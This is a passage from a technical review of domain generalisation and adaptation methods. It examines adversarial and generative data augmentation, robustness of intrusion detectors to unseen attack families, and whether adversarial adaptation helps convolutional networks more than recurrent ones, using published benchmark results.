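where $z(x)$ is the feature vector from the network's last hidden layer and $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term rewards a high loss, and the second keeps the altered sample close to the original. The label stays fixed throughout.

Volpi and colleagues measure distance between features because they want to allow large visible changes that leave the meaning alone, such as adding colour to a grey image. A limit on pixel changes would rule these out. Training then alternates between two steps:

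1. Train the network for a while on the current training set.
2. Copy a batch of samples, alter each copy by several gradient steps that increase the expression above, and add the copies to the training set with their original labels.

After a set number of rounds, the network trains on everything collected so far. Later rounds can alter samples that earlier rounds already altered, so the training set gradually spreads further from the source.

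The choice of $\kappa$ matters a lot. Suppose an intrusion detector has a single feature $z$, and its loss on an attack record is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, so a positive $z$ means the detector rates "attack" as more likely than not. One attack record starts at $z=2$, where the loss is 0.13 and the detector assigns 88% probability to "attack".

| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Feature after the search | Loss | Probability given to "attack" |
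|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.1 | −8.0 | 8.0 | 0.03% |

With $\kappa=0.1$, the search moves the record to a point where the detector is almost certain that the traffic is benign, but the record keeps the label "attack". If the altered record really looks like benign traffic, the label is now wrong and training on it does harm. In their theoretical analysis, Volpi and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ exceeds the greatest curvature of the loss, which is 0.25 here. That condition rules out the jump, but a developer can't easily check it for a deep network.

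The best $\kappa$ also depends on how far away the new environment is, which nobody knows in advance. Volpi and colleagues suggest training several networks with different values and using the most confident one for each test sample. They call this a heuristic, and networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

For large $\kappa$, the procedure is roughly equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty on how steeply the loss changes as the features change, so it favours networks that are stable around each training sample. This helps only if the new environment differs modestly from the old one, in a direction the search covers.

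### What the search gained on images

Volpi and colleagues found improvements across a range of unseen environments in their own tests, on digits and on street scenes in different seasons and weather. A later comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, was less favourable to their method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on one visual style at a time and tested it on the others. Among their datasets, PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home and DomainNet have more classes, and DomainNet has far more images.

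| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.80% | 43.60% | 23.77% |
| Volpi and colleagues' search | 61.11% | 44.75% | 24.26% |
| AdvST | 67.06% | 52.60% | 27.22% |
| AdvST with the Lyapunov-guided optimiser | 69.46% | 54.38% | 28.15% |

AdvST, an existing method, also searches for changes that raise the loss, but it adjusts the settings of whole-image transformations instead of individual pixels. It accounts for 9.26 of the 11.66 points gained on PACS. The new part adds the other 2.40 points by changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the network's weights, and doesn't directly change the augmented images.

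The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a tiny difference in the weights grows or shrinks as training proceeds:

$$\text{LE}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\ln\frac{\lVert\delta\theta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta\theta_0\rVert}.$$

Two nearly identical networks become more alike during training if the exponent is negative and drift apart if it is positive. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, where they expect the network to explore more varied solutions without becoming unstable. Whenever the exponent rises by $\Delta$, they multiply the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\Delta}$; otherwise they leave it unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, a rise of 0.5 cuts the learning rate by about 5%.

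This rule can only lower the learning rate, so some of the benefit may come from a lower rate late in training. Comparing it with an ordinary learning-rate schedule that decreases over time would help separate this effect from any benefit specific to the rule. The weight decay used on PACS was the value that scored best in the tuning experiments on PACS, so selection on test data may also have contributed to the 2.40 points.

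Volpi and colleagues' original search gained 3.3 points on PACS, 1.2 on Office-Home and 0.5 on DomainNet. Even these figures are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report two sets of PACS results for the search. The averages nearly agree (61.11% and 61.62%), but one of the four component scores is 43.66% in one set and 60.39% in the other.

The advantage is less clear with several real sources. When Zhang and colleagues trained on three PACS styles and held out the fourth, their full method scored 84.52%, against 84.34% for the best competing method and 83.02% for the original search. AdvST without the new optimiser came last, at 81.05%. They report no score for ordinary training in this setting, so it is unclear whether adversarial augmentation helps once three real environments are available.

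### Resistance to attack is a different property

A network trained or tested against the worst perturbations is not necessarily prepared for unseen environments. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) examines a version of this problem in intrusion detection. Zaro originally planned to use altered copies of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and added unseen attacks only as a check. The results on the two did not match, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

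The study used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a one-dimensional convolutional network and FT-Transformer, a small transformer for tabular data. Zaro set each detector's alarm threshold to flag about 1% of benign traffic. In one test, Zaro altered known attacks to evade detection, changing only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could influence. The largest permitted change roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. In the other test, Zaro retrained the detectors without one of six attack families, such as port scans or password guessing, and measured how much of that family they caught. A smaller experiment repeated both tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

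| Detector | 2017: altered known attacks | 2017: unseen families | 2018: altered known attacks | 2018: unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional | 90.9% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | not tested | not tested |

On the 2017 data, the two tree-based detectors were equally robust, but one caught almost twice as much of the unseen families as the other. Zaro also solved the evasion problem for both detectors with an exact method, which confirmed that almost no alteration within the limits would work. Their high robustness scores are therefore not explained by a weak search for evasions.

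Detection of a new family could also depend on the random seed. FT-Transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four, though each test had only 221 botnet records. Testing on blends of records from two known families was no better at revealing these failures, because the detectors caught between 71% and 95% of the blends.

The likely reason is that an altered record stays close to the attack it came from, while a new attack family may look nothing like any known one. Zaro trained all the detectors in the ordinary way, so the study does not show whether adversarial augmentation would have helped them. It also kept the computer network the same and changed only the type of attack. Its results do rule out using a robustness score as evidence that a detector will cope with something new.

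### Generating whole samples

Generative augmentation replaces the search with a model that produces complete samples. A full version of the procedure has four steps.

1. Train a generator on the source data, with the class and the environment as extra inputs.
2. Request combinations that are rare or missing, or an environment code partway between two known ones.
3. Discard samples that fail a check, for example because a classifier trained on real data disagrees with their label.
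4. Mix the remaining samples with real data in a chosen ratio and train the network as usual.

Generated data helps most clearly when it fills in missing combinations. In the earlier example of the hall and the office, people walk in 90% of the hall recordings and 10% of the office ones, and sit in the rest. With 100 recordings from each room, a developer could generate 80 of people sitting in the hall and 80 of people walking in the office. Each room would then have 90 recordings of each activity, so a model could no longer use the room as a shortcut to predict the activity, even though no new environment had been created.

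The filter in step 3 removes samples with the wrong label, but its classifier, trained on the source rooms, may also reject correctly labelled samples that differ from its training data, which are the ones most likely to resemble a new room.

### Separating the two halves of DGSense

Many systems use a simpler procedure. *DGSense* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is an autoencoder with an extra loss term that keeps its compressed vectors close to a standard normal distribution. To make a new sample, DGSense compresses a real recording, adds random noise to the vector and decodes the result. The new sample keeps the original's label, and the generator takes neither the class nor the environment as input.

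Each Wi-Fi sample has three parts: amplitude, phase and a spectrogram that shows frequency shifts caused by movement. The generator produces all three from the same noisy vector so that they stay consistent with one another.

DGSense then applies episodic training, which doesn't depend on generated data. It trains a separate network for each source environment and freezes it. A main network must then classify the samples correctly, its features must work with each frozen network's classifier, and its classifier must work with each frozen network's features. The aim resembles that of alignment.

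In the Wi-Fi test, six volunteers traced six letters in the air, 20 times each, in four rooms. The complete system raised accuracy from about 25% to about 80% for people absent from the training data, and from about 20% to about 80% in new rooms. Random guessing would score 17%. Further tests on new users in two of the rooms measured the generator's contribution.

| Training data | New users, laboratory | New users, small meeting room |
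|---|---|---|
| No generated samples | 74.8% | 78.4% |
| The three parts generated separately | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| The three parts generated together | 84.6% | 86.9% |

The generator added 8.5 to 9.8 points. If the first row still includes episodic training, as the set-up implies, most of the jump from 25% came from it. Zhou and colleagues did not test the Wi-Fi generator without episodic training, so their effects can't be fully separated. The 25% baseline is also surprisingly low for a network that scored 97.8% on familiar people, and an undertrained baseline would exaggerate how much episodic training helped.

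Generating the three parts separately (middle row) also added samples, but accuracy fell slightly. The gain therefore can't come from a larger training set alone, and inconsistent samples can cancel it out.

When Zhou and colleagues tested DGSense on recognising activities by radar, the generator and episodic training contributed about equally. Accuracy on new users was 97.5% with both, 91.4% without the generator and 91.7% without episodic training. Adversarial alignment, which had access to unlabelled recordings from the new users, scored 89.6% with a quarter of those recordings and 95.3% with half of them, so DGSense did better without any. DGSense's feature extractors are all convolutional.

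To check the quality of the generated Wi-Fi samples, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on real data and tested it on the generated samples. It scored 97.0%, close to its accuracy on real recordings of familiar people. They take this as evidence that the generated data follow the same distribution as the real data. The result suggests that the labels are reliable, but also that the generator mostly added variety within the known environments, which makes its samples a poor substitute for data from a new room.

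### Imitating the target from a few recordings

Generating realistic data is easier with some data from the target environment. *Universal Robust Speech Adaptation for Cross-Domain Speech Recognition and Enhancement* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents URSA-GAN, which makes clean speech sound as if it had been recorded in the target environment. It needs 40 unlabelled recordings from that environment, so it is a method for domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

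One encoder summarises the background noise in a target recording, and a second summarises the distortion from the microphone. The generator receives a clean recording along with both summaries. A discriminator compares the generator's output with real target recordings, and other loss terms penalise output that lacks the requested noise and microphone characteristics. A final loss term makes each short stretch of the output resemble the same stretch of the original more than other stretches, so the words should stay the same and the original transcript should still be correct.

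The main test used Hakka speech recorded on a webcam, with added sounds such as church bells and a vacuum cleaner. The recogniser was the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's pretrained speech transformer. The score is the character error rate.

| Training data for the recogniser | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Source recordings from one microphone | 32.43% |
| Real recordings from several other microphones | 28.99% |
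| Speech generated from one source microphone | 27.19% |
| Speech generated from all the other microphones | 28.74% |
| Labelled target recordings | 20.31% |

The generated speech closed 43% of the gap between training on source data and training on labelled target data. Real recordings from other microphones closed 28% of it without using any target data. Recording on more devices is therefore a serious alternative to building a generator when a developer has no target data.

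Generating data from all the other microphones worked less well than generating it from one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator learns a weaker transformation when its inputs are already close to the target, but they did not test this. The method also did not help at one of the four noise levels, where the error rate rose from 20.53% to 21.01%.

URSA-GAN can also add random noise to the summaries to try to cover conditions beyond the 40 recordings. In a test on removing noise from speech, this raised a standard quality score from 3.13 to 3.16. The 40 recordings came from the same test set as the rest of the evaluation, so the small gain is not evidence that the method generalises further.

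### How generated data can mislead

A generator trained on data from three rooms has no information about a metal cabinet in a fourth. It can recombine what it has learned, and its designers can build in assumptions, for example that adding noise to a compressed recording imitates the differences between people. The generated data help if such an assumption is right, but generating more samples can't correct a wrong assumption.

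Generators pretrained on outside data are a partial exception, because they may have learned about backgrounds or styles that are missing from the sources. But they can also produce images that don't match their labels. In *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) augmented small image datasets with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator. Plain Stable Diffusion raised a classifier's accuracy from 6.8% to 42.4% on pet photographs, but lowered it from 76.3% to 51.6% on abdominal CT scans. This is plausibly because the model draws cats and dogs well but organs badly, so many of the generated scans no longer showed the labelled organ.

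The paper's own method, LSADA, isolates the part of the image that determines the class, alters it only mildly and uses Stable Diffusion to generate a new background around it. It scored 89.7% on the pets and 81.8% on the scans. LSADA also adjusts the strength of the alteration for each image, making stronger changes to images that are already easy to classify, so protecting the labelled object may not explain the whole improvement.

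#### Noise with the wrong physical form

Even a plausible perturbation can be unrealistic. Wi-Fi researchers often simulate poor conditions by adding random Gaussian noise to recorded CSI. *CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference at the antenna doesn't change the recorded CSI in this way. A receiver's automatic gain control reduces the amplification of strong incoming signals before the receiver measures the channel.

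Suppose a clean signal has power 1 and interference adds power 3, for a total of 4. Amplitude is the square root of power, so the typical amplitude would double without gain control. If gain control keeps the total power constant, it halves all the amplitudes, so the recorded amplitude stays at 1 and the original signal's part of it shrinks to 0.5. Adding the same interference to a clean recording afterwards would instead raise the amplitude to 2 and leave the original signal at full strength.

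Bouferroum and colleagues tested this with a radio jammer because they could control its interference. They simulated jamming in several ways, trained five kinds of classifier to detect it, and tested them on real jamming. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a jammed sample a higher score than a clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Source of the jammed training data | Average AUC |
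|---|---|
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.522 |
| Amplitudes rescaled at each frequency, plus noise | 0.826 |
| Calibrated simulation | 0.904 |
| Real jamming | 0.967 |

Three of the five classifiers trained on added noise did worse than guessing, because they had learned from larger rises in amplitude than real receivers report. Simple rescaling recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance. The calibrated simulation goes further by adjusting the whole distribution of amplitudes at each frequency and then reordering the values so that amplitudes across frequencies rise and fall together as they do in real recordings.

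Calibrating the simulation requires paired recordings, with and without jamming, from the receiver in its actual position. When Bouferroum and colleagues calibrated on four receivers and simulated the fifth, their combined error score was 5.82, compared with 1.30 when they calibrated on all five. The simulation is therefore realistic only for places where someone has already recorded the effect of jamming.

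They also compared their method with the noise used in AirFi, the Wi-Fi domain generalisation method from the first section. After calibration on recordings from a change of room, their method's error in the amplitude distribution was 0.06, against 1.30 for AirFi's noise. This comparison measures realism, not gesture recognition accuracy. Unrealistic noise can still be useful if it discourages a network from relying on fragile details, so the result doesn't show that AirFi's augmentation fails.

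### Extra samples or an explicit constraint

Altered samples can do more than enlarge the training set. Robey uses them in model-based domain generalisation, which first learns a transformation $G(x,e)$ that redraws an input $x$ as if it came from environment $e$. The simplest use of $G$ would be to add the redrawn samples to the training data. Robey's method instead minimises the ordinary loss subject to a constraint for every environment $e$:

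$$\mathbb E\,\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(G(x,e))\big)\Big]\le\tau,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The constraint is similar to the term that Kaya and colleagues used for programs that had run in two sandboxes, but it applies to predictions instead of features and uses a generated partner instead of a real one.

Plain augmentation and the constraint treat a correct but less confident prediction differently. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for an original image and 0.55 for its redrawn copy, so both predictions are correct. With plain augmentation, the copy's loss of 0.60 is one term in an average, and lower losses on other images can offset it. The constraint counts the gap of 0.40 between the two predictions against a fixed limit, and better accuracy on other images can't offset it.

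On ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which colour predicts the class in some environments and is misleading in another, augmentation alone was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the constrained method. ColoredMNIST is close to ideal for such a constraint, because only colour changes between environments and a transformation that changes colour can be learned from the source data. But the source data may not show how a new room or computer network will differ.

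### Do the gains carry over to other backbones?

Generated samples can be used to train any network, so they might help many. Xiang and colleagues tested this on three more convolutional networks, training each on the pet photographs plus five generated images per original.

| Network | Original images only | With LSADA images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 18.4% | 89.9% |
| WideResNet-50 | 32.0% | 90.4% |
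| MobileNet-V2 | 26.2% | 85.1% |

The gains are large and consistent, and they show that images from a generator already trained on a huge outside collection can make up for a shortage of data. However, all three networks were convolutional and started with random weights, and the test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs. The experiment therefore did not test recurrent networks or a new environment.

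Speech recognition provides some evidence that generated data can help pretrained transformers. On clean webcam recordings, URSA-GAN lowered the character error rate of all four sizes of Whisper that Wang and colleagues tested, from 10.24% to 8.14% for the smallest and from 3.88% to 3.25% for the largest. These gains again relied on recordings from the target environment.

The most relevant test for recurrent networks comes from hydrology. *GREAT* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained an LSTM to predict daily stream temperatures in river basins with no measurements in the training data. It used 26 years of data from one basin and a small number of labelled measurements from one or more reference basins. The method learns a transformation of the LSTM's inputs and hidden state. It first looks for changes that raise the prediction error while still allowing another network to reconstruct the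 original data. It then adjusts the transformation so that an LSTM trained on the altered data predicts well in the reference basins.

With one reference basin and 1% of its labels, the average error (RMSE) on the remaining basins was as follows.

| Method | Error in unseen basins |
|---|---|
| LSTM trained on the main basin only | 6.25 |
| Lens, a learned adversarial augmentation | 7.52 |
| DANN | 4.64 |
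| GREAT | 3.83 |

Lens, which inspired the first stage of GREAT, also makes the data harder while keeping them reconstructable, but it did worse than no augmentation. This may be because a reconstructable change can still invalidate the label. For example, adding five degrees to every air temperature is easy to undo, but a real stream would not stay at its old temperature in warmer air, so the original label would be wrong. The results fit the idea that a transformation needs guidance from at least one real environment besides the main source, though GREAT and Lens also differ in other ways.

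The plain LSTM is a weak baseline because it had no labels from the reference basin. Training it on the main basin plus the few labels from the reference basin would show how much of GREAT's advantage comes from the augmentation. DANN is a closer comparison because it also used samples from the reference basin.

Luo and colleagues then gave GREAT's augmented data to four other time-series networks, including two transformers, and all four became more accurate in unseen basins. This is the closest to a test of the same augmentation across different architectures in new environments, but they report the results only in a chart. Part of the improvement may also come from the reference labels, because these had shaped the augmented data, while the networks in the comparison trained only on the main basin.

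## Does adversarial adaptation help convolutional networks more than recurrent ones?

Luo and colleagues gave the same augmented data to several kinds of network, and all of them improved. For adversarial alignment, Wilson, Doppa and Cook (2020), in *Multi-Source Deep Domain Adaptation with Weak Supervision for Time-Series Sensor Data*, introduced CoDATS, a convolutional network trained with gradient reversal, and compared it with two recurrent networks that also used gradient reversal. CoDATS was far more accurate, but this doesn't settle whether convolutional networks benefit more from adaptation, because a network that was better before adaptation could still be more accurate afterwards while gaining less.

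### The CoDATS comparison

CoDATS has a one-dimensional convolutional backbone, while its competitors R-DANN and VRADA are recurrent. R-DANN uses an LSTM, and VRADA uses a variational recurrent network, which adds random hidden variables at every time step. Neither had public code, so Wilson and colleagues implemented both from the published descriptions.

All four datasets contain recordings from motion sensors. HAR, HHAR and WISDM cover everyday activities such as walking and sitting, and uWave covers hand gestures. Each person counts as an environment. For each dataset, Wilson and colleagues drew ten pairs of people at random. They trained the networks on labelled recordings from one person (the source) and unlabelled recordings from the other (the target), then tested them on further recordings from the target. Because the networks train on some of the target's recordings, this is domain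 adaptation, not generalisation to an unseen environment. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten pairs, with three runs per pair.

| Dataset | Convolutional, no adaptation | R-DANN (LSTM) | VRADA (variational recurrent) | CoDATS (convolutional) | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 69.2% | 70.2% | 70.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| HHAR | 64.8% | 68.7% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
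| WISDM | 56.8% | 48.3% | 61.2% | 70.0% | 98.5% |
| uWave | 91.0% | 48.4% | 19.7% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

CoDATS beat both recurrent networks on 36 of the 40 pairs. Adaptation also improved the convolutional network, by 19.2 points on HAR, 23.5 on HHAR, 13.2 on WISDM and 3.3 on uWave. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Wilson and colleagues used labelled validation data to pick the best of nine checkpoints. They describe the results as an approximate upper bound for methods that have no target labels.

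On HAR, the change in the convolutional network's accuracy after adaptation ranged from −8.8 to +54.7 points across pairs. The average gain was 2 points on the five pairs where the unadapted network already scored above 80%, and 36 points on the other five. Sorting the pairs by their unadapted score exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since some of the low scores were due to chance, but a network that starts at 90% has less to gain than one that starts at 40%. Any comparison of gains between backbones therefore has to account for each one's unadapted accuracy.

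In WISDM, unlike the other datasets, the mix of activities varies a lot from person to person. Zhao and colleagues proved that perfectly invariant features force errors when the mix differs in this way, so alignment may have held back all three adversarial networks on WISDM. Consistent with this, Wilson and colleagues also trained a version of CoDATS that was penalised when the proportions of activities in its predictions did not match the target person's actual proportions. This raised accuracy on WISDM from 70.0% to 75.8%, but changed it by less than two points on each of the other datasets.

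### The missing baseline

Wilson and colleagues give no score for an unadapted LSTM, so their results don't show how adaptation affected it. R-DANN, which uses an LSTM, scored 70.2% on HAR, one point above the unadapted model's 69.2%. But that unadapted model is a convolutional network, so the difference can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

The published results are equally consistent with adaptation helping the LSTM and with adaptation hurting it. If adaptation helped the LSTM exactly as much as it helped the convolutional network, the unadapted LSTM would have scored 51.0% on HAR, 45.2% on HHAR, 35.1% on WISDM and 45.1% on uWave. If the unadapted LSTM instead scored 75% on HAR, adaptation would have lowered its score there by almost five points.

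Wilson and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, attributing CoDATS's lead to its architecture because all three methods are adversarial. They also point out that the convolutional network sometimes beat the recurrent ones without any adaptation. It did so on all ten uWave pairs, which suggests that the recurrent networks had a problem there that had little to do with adaptation.

VRADA's scores on uWave support the same conclusion. On two of the pairs it scored exactly 12.5% in all three runs. uWave has eight gestures, so a network would get this score by giving the same answer for every recording. That looks like failed training rather than poor transfer. The uWave recordings are also the longest, at 315 time steps against 128 in the other datasets, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks have trouble adapting on long series. Data preparation may also have contributed,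 because Wilson and colleagues padded shorter gestures with zeros at the end. A recurrent network that takes its features from the last state would have to retain information about the gesture while processing those zeros.

Even the narrower conclusion about architecture assumes that the training suited all the networks equally well. Every network trained for 30,000 steps with the same learning rate, and a rate that works for a convolutional network may not work for a variational recurrent one. Wilson and colleagues may well be right that convolution is the better choice for these datasets, particularly as CoDATS needed only about a fifth of R-DANN's training time per step. But we can't tell from their experiment whether a backbone adapted badly or simply hadn't learned the task well.

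The number of source environments also matters. In another experiment on WISDM, Wilson and colleagues trained the convolutional network on data from up to 25 people at once.

| Source people | No adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 10.2 |
| 7 | 66.4% | 77.3% | 10.9 |
| 13 | 76.2% | 82.5% | 6.3 |
| 19 | 77.9% | 84.3% | 6.4 |
| 25 | 79.1% | 80.7% | 1.6 |

Ordinary training on more people raised the unadapted network's score from 50.3% to 79.1%. The network had no data from the target person, so this is a result in domain generalisation. The benefit of adaptation nearly vanished as the number of people grew. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a few people may move so differently from the rest that features shared by everyone lose useful information. R-DANN and VRADA accept only one source, so this comparison excludes them. Even if the backbone made no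 difference, a recurrent network tested with 25 sources could appear to gain far less from adaptation than CoDATS did with one.

### The same LSTM with and without gradient reversal

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment*, ran the control that the CoDATS comparison lacks, though on different data. They trained a plain LSTM on each source environment and compared it with R-DANN, the same kind of network with gradient reversal. The two had almost the same number of weights, 46,191 and 46,183 on one task.

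The networks had to forecast fine-particle air pollution in four Chinese cities, predict which hospital patients in four age groups would die, and detect a faulty valve in three boilers. Each city, age group or boiler was an environment, and Cai and colleagues tested every ordered pair within each task, 30 in all. As with CoDATS, the adaptation methods could use unlabelled data from the target. The table gives the average error (RMSE) for the forecasts, where lower is better, and the AUC in per cent for the other two tasks, where higher is better.

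| Task | Plain LSTM | LSTM with MMD | R-DANN | VRADA | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution (error) | 33.83 | 33.14 | 32.91 | 32.04 | 29.54 |
| Hospital deaths (AUC) | 75.82 | 76.33 | 76.46 | 77.23 | 79.16 |
| Boiler faults (AUC) | 81.19 | 81.92 | 82.03 | 82.55 | 84.53 |

Gradient reversal improved the LSTM on 28 of the 30 pairs, left one unchanged and made one slightly worse. The pairs aren't independent, because the same few cities, age groups and boilers recur in them, but this is still good evidence that adversarial alignment can help a recurrent network. The improvements were small, with forecast error falling by 2.7% and AUC rising by 0.64 points for hospital deaths and 0.84 for boilers. Matching averages with MMD worked nearly as well, so the adversarial part added little.

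SASA, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, also uses LSTMs but achieved larger gains. It has one LSTM for each measured variable, and an attention mechanism identifies which variables tend to move together and with what delay. Training then makes these relationships, rather than the feature vectors, similar across environments. With about the same number of weights, SASA cut the forecast error by 12.7% and raised both AUCs by 3.3 points. R-DANN's gains were between a fifth and a quarter as large.

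Alignment accounts for only part of SASA's advantage. When Cai and colleagues removed the term that aligns the relationships, the forecast error rose only from 29.54 to 30.39, still well below the plain LSTM's 33.83, and the AUCs fell by about one point each. Removing SASA's other alignment term, which makes the lengths of the relevant stretches of data alike, had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues never removed both at once, so much of the improvement may be due to the attention mechanism and the separate LSTMs. Removing the alignment of relationships hurt SASA about as much as gradient reversal helped the plain LSTM.

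R-DANN gained a fraction of an AUC point and CoDATS gained 19 points of accuracy on HAR, but this doesn't show that adversarial adaptation helps convolutional networks more, because the tasks, the metrics and the size of the shift all differ. Cai and colleagues also did not train a convolutional network in the same way on the R-DANN tasks, and one might have gained just as little.

The results for VRADA, which applies adversarial training to a variational recurrent network, depend heavily on the data and the implementation. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it did better than R-DANN on all three tasks. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, it was level with R-DANN on two datasets, better on WISDM and much worse on uWave.

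### Larger gains for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have gained much more from gradient reversal in at least one other application. In *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues (2019) predicted whether a driver was about to turn left or right, change lanes to the left or right, or go straight. Their network received up to five seconds of data on the driver's head movements and gaze, along with facts about the road such as whether a junction was ahead. Separate LSTM layers processed the different kinds of data, and a GRU layer combined the head and gaze features.

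Tonutti and colleagues tested the network in two ways. In the first, they held out one driver at a time from Brain4Cars, a public dataset recorded on real roads. They trained the network on labelled clips from the other drivers and some unlabelled clips from the held-out driver, then tested it on that driver's remaining clips. In the second, they used Brain4Cars as the source and 113 clips from a driving simulator as the target. The simulator clips showed five people playing a truck-driving game modified to include a car. The table gives F1 scores that exclude predictions of going straight.

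| Target | No adaptation | Gradient reversal | Gradient reversal, starting from source-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver, average of six | 58.0% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Simulator | 29.0% | 42.6% | 62.7% |

Gradient reversal alone added 10.1 and 13.6 points, similar to CoDATS's gains, though the tasks and metrics again differ. The results in the last column look even better, but they combine the effects of alignment and extra training, since the network had already learned from the source data before adaptation began. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an unadapted network given the same total amount of training.

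The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets were small, particularly for the simulator, so a handful of clips could move the F1 by several points. Tonutti and colleagues also report that a reversal weight of about 1 performed best. If they judged this by results on the target drivers, the choice used target labels, as it did for CoDATS. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for improvements of more than ten points in both tests, which are enough to reject the idea that gradient reversal doesn't work on recurrent networks.

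Engineers have also used DANN with recurrent networks on other problems. Cai and colleagues took their version of R-DANN from da Costa and colleagues, who developed it to predict the remaining useful life of engines. In Luo and colleagues' tests on stream temperatures, an LSTM with DANN also beat a plain LSTM, though the plain LSTM had no data from the reference basin.

A recurrent network's success on its own task doesn't show that it gained as much from adaptation as a convolutional network would have. Tonutti and colleagues had no convolutional backbone for comparison, and Wilson and colleagues had no unadapted LSTM.

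### What AdaTime can and can't show

In *ADATIME*, Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022) object that earlier studies compared adaptation methods using recurrent backbones with others using convolutional ones, so a better backbone could be mistaken for a better method. To avoid this, their AdaTime benchmark runs 11 adaptation methods on the same backbone, with the same data preparation and training procedure, on ten transfers from each of five datasets.

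This makes AdaTime a fair test of adaptation methods, but not of convolution against recurrence, because its three standard backbones are all convolutional. They are a small network with three convolutional blocks, an 18-layer residual network, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The TCN's filters use only earlier time steps and skip some of them to cover a longer stretch.

Ragab and colleagues ran one experiment with an LSTM, reported in their supplement. They tested it with ten of the methods on HAR, the smartphone dataset that Wilson and colleagues also used. The table compares the LSTM with the small convolutional network on some of those methods. DIRT-T, the most accurate method, combines a domain classifier with training that keeps predictions confident and stable under small changes to the input.

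| Method | LSTM, F1 | Convolutional, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not reported | 65.9% |
| MMD | 51.7% | 82.3% |
| CORAL | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| DANN | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| CDAN | 56.7% | 90.7% |
| DIRT-T | 66.2% | 93.7% |

The LSTM scored at least 27 points below the convolutional network with each of the ten methods. This is better evidence than the CoDATS comparison because the same group ran the same methods on both backbones, and it is a strong reason to choose a convolutional network for this dataset. But the LSTM's score without adaptation is again missing, so the results don't show which backbone gained more from adaptation. DANN added about 22 points to the convolutional network. It would have added the same to the LSTM if the unadapted LSTM scored 39%, but only 6 points if it scored 55%.

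The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent answer. Five of the ten methods match statistics directly, without a domain classifier. Their average F1 was 51.8% for the LSTM and 87.6% for the convolutional network. DANN beat that average by 9.2 points on the LSTM but by only 0.7 on the convolutional network, so the LSTM appears to benefit more from adversarial training when those five methods are the baseline. They can't stand in for an unadapted network, because they had already helped the convolutional network a great deal and may have helped or harmed the LSTM. But the reversal shows that absolute scores are a poor measure of the gain from adversarial training.

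An LSTM trained on labelled target data would also be useful. The convolutional network scored 100% on HAR when trained this way, so its errors after adaptation are due to the change of person. There is no such score for the LSTM, so its low scores could equally mean that it never learned to recognise the activities properly.

#### The effect of choosing the settings

AdaTime also shows that the measured benefit of adaptation depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms. Ragab and colleagues tried 100 combinations of these settings for each method and dataset, and compared four rules for choosing the best one. The simplest rule is to choose the combination with the lowest loss on source data. Another, DEV, does the same but gives more weight to source samples that resemble the target data. The other two rules use target labels, one with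 five per class and the other with a large set. The table shows the results of all four rules for DANN on the small convolutional network.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Source labels | DEV | Five target labels per class | Many target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 65.9% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| WISDM | 48.6% | 56.5% | 62.4% | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| HHAR | 63.1% | 76.1% | 61.7% | 73.6% | 77.9% |
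| Sleep stages | 51.7% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Machine faults | 72.5% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 80.9% | 84.1% |

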